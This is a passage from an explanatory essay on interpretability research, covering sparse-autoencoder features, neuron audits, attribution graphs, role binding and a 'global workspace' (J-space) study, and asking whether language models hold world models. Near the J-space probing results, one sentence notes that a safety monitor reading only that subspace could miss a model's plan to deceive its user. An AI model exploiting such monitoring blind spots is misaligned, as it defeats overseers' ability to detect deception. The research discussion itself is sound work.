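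Jørgensen and Hansen found, however, that they could choose features only by when they were active, and raising those features still produced the matching topic. This is more informative about whether features are a model's own concepts than the comparison with prompting. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that asking for baseball works better than altering the activations. Jørgensen and Hansen had also selected features using a measure of their effect on the output, but leaving it out made little difference. The SAE's training required neither the match with the tags nor the effect on the output, so the agreement between them is good evidence that some features pick out directions the model uses for those topics.

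By 2025, disappointing results had begun to change the field. Jedryszek and Crook describe a large study that year by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which classifiers built on SAE features had no consistent advantage over good classifiers built directly on the activations. Google DeepMind gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority that year because its researchers saw better uses for their time. That decision is weak evidence about whether features are concepts, since a direction could be exactly what a model uses and still be inconvenient for engineers.

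### The case for neurons

The most radical response is to stop looking for hidden features and return to studying the model's neurons. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that the neuron wasn't a natural unit for human understanding. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this conclusion rested on a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find a circuit in an image-recognition network, and that circuit made superposition a leading explanation.

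In that network, a car detector seemed to spread its signal among dog neurons for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination, so later layers were not recovering the signal. After changes to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

Cammarata's main figures for language models come from an early audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's positive and negative activations can mean different things, so each counts as a separate *pole* in the audit. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

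On this account, many apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's job expands during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of inputs might think they were random. But Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% estimate depends on what counts as one job and how much weight to give weak activations. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because they share a history, the standard is looser than the one earlier researchers applied to neurons.

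Tigges and colleagues provide more exact measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the comparison was with random text, which is usually easy to tell apart from text about, say, Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

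These measurements came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post, tested how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also notes that the model Tigges and colleagues studied has a shared expert that is always on. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under their rule from 7.8% to about 18%. A test of Cammarata's 90% estimate is still to come.

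This reply weakens the case that a model's computation is simple, but not necessarily the case that its parts are readable, because a complex computation can be made of parts that are each easy to understand. Arora and colleagues did find neurons as sparse as SAE features, but they were tracing particular computations, which may involve few of the neurons that are active at the time.

Neurons have some practical value too. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons for safety applications by what activates them and what they add to the residual stream. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

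If the case for neurons holds up, it removes two of the objections to features. A neuron adds the same vector to the residual stream each time, multiplied by its activation:

what the neurons in a layer add = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here a is a neuron's activation and v is its fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's reconstruction, but it is exact. The vectors are also part of the model, so they don't depend on the random seed used to train a second network. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when they move its output to most other layers.

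Labels are still a problem. For example, the automatic description of the "John" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't mention that name. Neurons also don't capture what attention adds to the residual stream, and a concept may depend on many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent related concepts.

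An SAE feature might therefore be a useful summary of what many neurons and attention heads have written, even if it isn't one of the model's basic parts. Anthropic could test this for the Golden Gate Bridge feature by tracing which neurons write along its direction. If neurons for San Francisco, bridges and the colour red each contributed a little, the feature would be a combination that later layers may or may not treat as a unit. If later layers responded differently to the combination than to its parts, there would be a good case for calling it one of the model's own concepts.

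## Whether concept features add up to a world model

Suppose someone settled the doubts about features and showed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature really is Claude 3 Sonnet's own concept of the bridge. One could then argue from concepts to a world model:

1. Features stand for things in the world, such as bridges, cities and people.
2. The distances between features mirror relations between those things.
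3. The model combines features to reach answers.
4. Therefore, the model has a world model.

There is some truth in each premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### Same concepts, different situations

"Ann moves the keys from the drawer to the shelf" and "Ann moves the keys from the shelf to the drawer" would activate the same features for Ann, keys, moving, drawers and shelves, even though the keys end up in different places. These features give a model the vocabulary to describe either situation, but they don't specify which one has occurred.

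The second premise has the same problem that came up with San Francisco's neighbours on the feature map, which is that features may be close because people mention the two things together. Similarity is also too simple to capture most relations. Sacramento is the capital of California and not the reverse, but their cosine similarity is the same in both directions. And the directions on the map don't change as the model reads, even when Ann moves the keys, so at best the map could record general facts about the world, as an atlas does. Any record of the current situation must lie in which features are active, how strongly and at which tokens.

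The third premise is more promising because it concerns how the model uses its features. But a system that only adds up associations also combines features, in a sense. A model of Ann's room would have to assign the concepts to roles (who moved what, from where to where), update them after each move and predict what follows.

### From Kobe Bryant to Sacramento

Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". Bryant played for the Los Angeles Lakers, so the answer is Sacramento, but the prompt mentions neither Los Angeles nor California.

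The researchers removed features one at a time and measured how much less the model favoured "Sacramento" over "Albany", the capital of New York. They also used a faster estimate:

estimated effect = strength of the feature × (direction of the feature · gradient)

The gradient lists how quickly the preference for "Sacramento" would change if each entry of the residual stream changed slightly.

Features for the Lakers and for California were among those that mattered most, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by activation strength. Someone reading a list of the twenty most active features would therefore have missed the steps that connect the player to the answer.

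That is evidence that the model uses these concepts, but not that it uses them in order. The SAE covers a single layer, where all the features appear together. The Lakers feature might help produce the California feature, or each might separately make "Sacramento" more likely because the words often occur together.

### From Dallas to Austin

An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features in different layers contribute to one another and to the output on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with the attention patterns held fixed, and added error terms for whatever it got wrong. Each arrow in the graph has a size:

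contribution of one feature to another = strength of the first × weight of the connection between them

One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas contribute to features for Texas. Other features make the model more likely to name a capital, and together with the Texas features they lead to "Austin". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

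The researchers then tested the graph on the real model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the Kobe Bryant result, because the hypothesis predicted a particular wrong answer.

However, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful graphs captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt but not why attention moved it there. This is a serious gap in the evidence for a world model, since a model of a situation depends on connecting the right things with one another.

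Claude 3.5 Haiku evidently combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Both are permanent, so it could have stored them in its weights. Looking up one and then the other is more than word association, but nothing in the example changes, so the model doesn't have to keep track of a situation.

### Circles and curves

A model can also represent relations between concepts through the shape in which it arranges them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped SAE features with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found groups that placed the days of the week around a circle, and others that did so for the months.

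A circle fits the days of the week because Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, which is impossible if the days lie in order along a straight line. A model could also answer questions such as "Two days from Saturday is" by rotating around the circle, as the network that learned to add on a clock did.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered most questions of this kind correctly. When the researchers moved the starting day to another point on the circle, the answers tended to change accordingly. So the models use the circle, though the experiment doesn't show how they do the addition.

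This answers part of the objection to the second premise. The circle may well come from patterns in text, but the model still uses an arrangement that matches the order of the days. The calendar is an easy case, however, because the order of the days is a human convention, and text about it can hardly differ from the facts in the way that text about cities can.

Curved arrangements also affect steering. On a circle of radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). The midpoint of the straight line between them is about (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where no day lies. Following the circle instead would lead through Tuesday and Wednesday. In 2026, researchers tried steering along curved structures. If many concepts have such shapes, treating each feature as a separate direction hides relations that the model uses.

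### Binding concepts into roles

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a proposal from the 1990s for how a vector can encode who did what. The proposal separates *fillers* from *roles*. If keys are moved from a drawer to a shelf, the drawer and the shelf are fillers, and the place the keys leave and the place they reach are their roles. Each filler is multiplied by its role, and the products are added up.

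Suppose that the drawer is (2, 1) and the shelf is (1, 3), and that the roles are "from" = (1, 0) and "to" = (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of a filler by every entry of its role puts the "from" place in the first two positions of a longer vector and the "to" place in the last two:

| Event | Sum of the concepts | Sum with roles |
|---|---|---|
| From the drawer to the shelf | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
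| From the shelf to the drawer | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

The plain sums are the same, while the sums with roles differ. In a real network the roles needn't occupy separate positions, so the general formula allows for a further linear transformation:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Here f is a filler, r is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b are learned numbers.

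A model could instead have a separate feature for every combination of object and place, such as "keys in the drawer". But 1,000 objects and 1,000 places would require a million features, and each new object would require another thousand.

McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, as it worked on arithmetic, logic, code and English sentences. They then replaced the input's activations at every layer with vectors computed from the formula. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's on all six tasks.

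They also edited single roles. In the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then continued the text as if the economists had been polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time. Edits to move a letter from one list to another in a computer program worked 95% of the time.

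In another experiment, they tested whether fillers and roles are separate parts. They fitted the formula to activations from several language models but left out certain combinations, such as a particular noun as the subject. If each combination had its own unrelated vector, the formula could not predict the missing ones better than guessing. With three unknown fillers and three empty roles, for example, a guess would be right one time in six. The formula did substantially better than that, so the models seem to combine concepts and roles systematically.

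This is the best answer to the objection that features are only a vocabulary. But the researchers chose the possible roles themselves, and a good fit shows that the formula captures what the model needs for the task, not that the model uses those exact roles. Roles based on word order fitted much better than grammatical roles at the full stops of complicated sentences, which suggests that the representation there records the text more than the event. In GPT-OSS, however, edits that followed the structure of a sentence worked, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed.

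Also, editing a role makes the language model behave as if it had read a different sentence, which is not the same as updating a situation. A model of Ann's room would have to update the location of the keys based on what Ann does next.

Other studies look at how models retrieve the right pair. After reading "Ann loves pie" in a list of similar statements, a model has to retrieve Ann when asked who loves pie. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models on ten such tasks. Earlier work had suggested that models find Ann by her position in the list, but that method became unreliable as the list grew. The models also find Ann through the word "pie" and through a more direct pointer to her. A simulation that combined all three methods matched the models' predictions 95% of the time.

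*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) describes something more like a table, with a cell for each combination of an entity and a relation. The cells lie in a space of only a few dimensions. Changing the activations along two of those dimensions made the model answer with the attribute from a different cell. This table is surprisingly close to the data structure Marcus asks for, one that people can point to, although it covers only a short text and nobody designed it.

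### Concepts that a model can report

The role experiments concern what a model encodes. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, examines which concepts a model can put into words and reason with. These seem to form a small set, which the researchers compare to the *global workspace* of a theory in neuroscience. On that theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic, and we become aware of information when it enters a workspace that many other processes can read.

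The researchers looked for this set with a method called the *Jacobian lens*. They calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave a matrix J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling step,

word scores = U × J × activation

where U is the matrix that the model itself uses to score possible next tokens. Each word thus has a direction that makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt.

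An activation usually contains about 25 of these directions at above-chance strength, and together they account for less than 10% of its variance. The *J-space* is the part of activation space that combinations of so few directions can reach.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with one unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

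Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, typically by about 17% of its depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number of legs. It is also evidence against the possibility that the spider direction worked only because it already contained some of the direction for "8".

The experiments with countries bear more directly on world models. The researchers swapped the model's representation of France for that of China in the same way across several prompts, and the model gave China's capital, language and continent. If the model stored these facts separately, each would need its own change. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 cases, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for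 numbers. About half of the attempts failed even at double strength, perhaps because the model often represents a concept in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one:

| Task | Usual output | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Say hello in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
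| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |

The model evidently has more than one record of the language, because changing the one it uses to answer questions had no effect on the one it uses to write. If it had a single, unified model of the situation, the change would have affected both the answers and the writing.

Removing the ten strongest J-space directions at each token also affected some tasks much more than others. When the researchers did this across enough layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on questions that required an unstated intermediate step, but the model could still classify the mood of a text and find answers in a passage.

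### Doubts about the workspace

Nanda, who earlier found the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT, reviewed the study at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he says there is overwhelming evidence that models store intermediate steps in a shared space, and reports that his team reproduced the core results in Qwen 3.6 27B. But he considers the lens a rough approximation that will miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. On some prompts in Qwen, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the order of the steps was less clear than in Claude. He is also unsure how many of the finer details will hold in other models.

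The Anthropic researchers acknowledge several of these weaknesses. The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens, and they can't interpret some of its readings. An older method, which applies the model's final matrix directly to earlier layers, finds much of the same structure. The researchers also decided where the workspace ends partly after seeing the results.

The comparison with the brain has limits too. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that brains keep information in the workspace through loops of activity, which transformers largely lack, though they still find the parallels striking. The missing loops matter to the question of a world model, whether or not Claude is conscious, because the number of layers limits how many updates a transformer can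 make in sequence before writing the next token, as with Othello-GPT.

The most important limitation for the argument from features is that the lens produces a list of words. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they relate. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the J-space also contains the roles. They used pairs of sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor, and trained probes to tell who did what in three open models. Guessing would give 50%:

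| Activations that the probe reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98–99% |
| Random part of the same size as the J-space part | 59–64% |
| J-space part | 57–59% |

The J-space was no better than a random part of the activations for identifying roles, so the models seem to store most of that information elsewhere. A safety monitor that read only the J-space might therefore confuse a model that plans to deceive the user with a user who plans to deceive the model.

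The high score for the whole stream also calls for caution. When Dawlah and colleagues trained the probe on two pairs of people and tested it on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell below 50%. The probe had apparently learned something about particular pairs rather than a general direction for "the one who acts". Accuracy was somewhat higher at the word for the person, at 59% to 64%.

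Experiments on whether the J-space helps with binding gave mixed results. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the J-space's strongest directions at the word for the person reduced accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while the model still did well on a different question about the same people. The other two models showed no such specific damage. Steering also failed to change the roles, but this is weak evidence because the edits did not pass a check that they were strong enough.

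### Concepts, states and principles

Beckmann and Queloz describe three tiers of understanding that can be used to compare these results. The lowest is having concepts, which connect the different ways the same thing can appear. The next is understanding the state of the world, which requires connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. The highest is understanding principles, where a compact rule replaces many separate facts. The network that learned to add on a clock by rotation is a good example of the highest tier.

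On these definitions, the results reach different levels:

| Result | Highest tier it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Concepts | Facts that connect the bridge with other things |
| Kobe Bryant and Dallas prompts | States of the world, for permanent facts | Any change to keep track of |
| Exchanging France for China | States of the world, for permanent facts | Reliable effects on every question |
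| Circles of days and months | Concepts, and possibly principles | Evidence of how the model adds |
| Editing roles in GPT-OSS | States of the world, for a described situation | Updates that follow from events |

The middle tier combines knowing permanent facts with tracking change, and a model may be able to do one without the other. For example, it may know that Dallas is in Texas but be unable to keep track of where Ann's keys are as they are moved around a room. Most of the evidence from features concerns permanent facts, whereas Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is evidence of tracking change. None of the experiments in the table tests whether a model updates all the consequences of an event in a story when that event is changed.

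Beckmann and Queloz also argue that a model keeps its simpler mechanisms when it reaches a higher tier. They recommend asking which mechanism handles a particular task instead of assigning the whole model to a tier, because heuristics, memorised facts and general rules can all operate in the same model. The experiments support this, since models use several methods to find Ann, and Claude keeps writing Spanish after researchers make it report that the language is French.

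This makes it risky to generalise from one well-understood answer. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, changing what a model has stored about Texas might not be enough to correct its answer, because the direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" would still be there.
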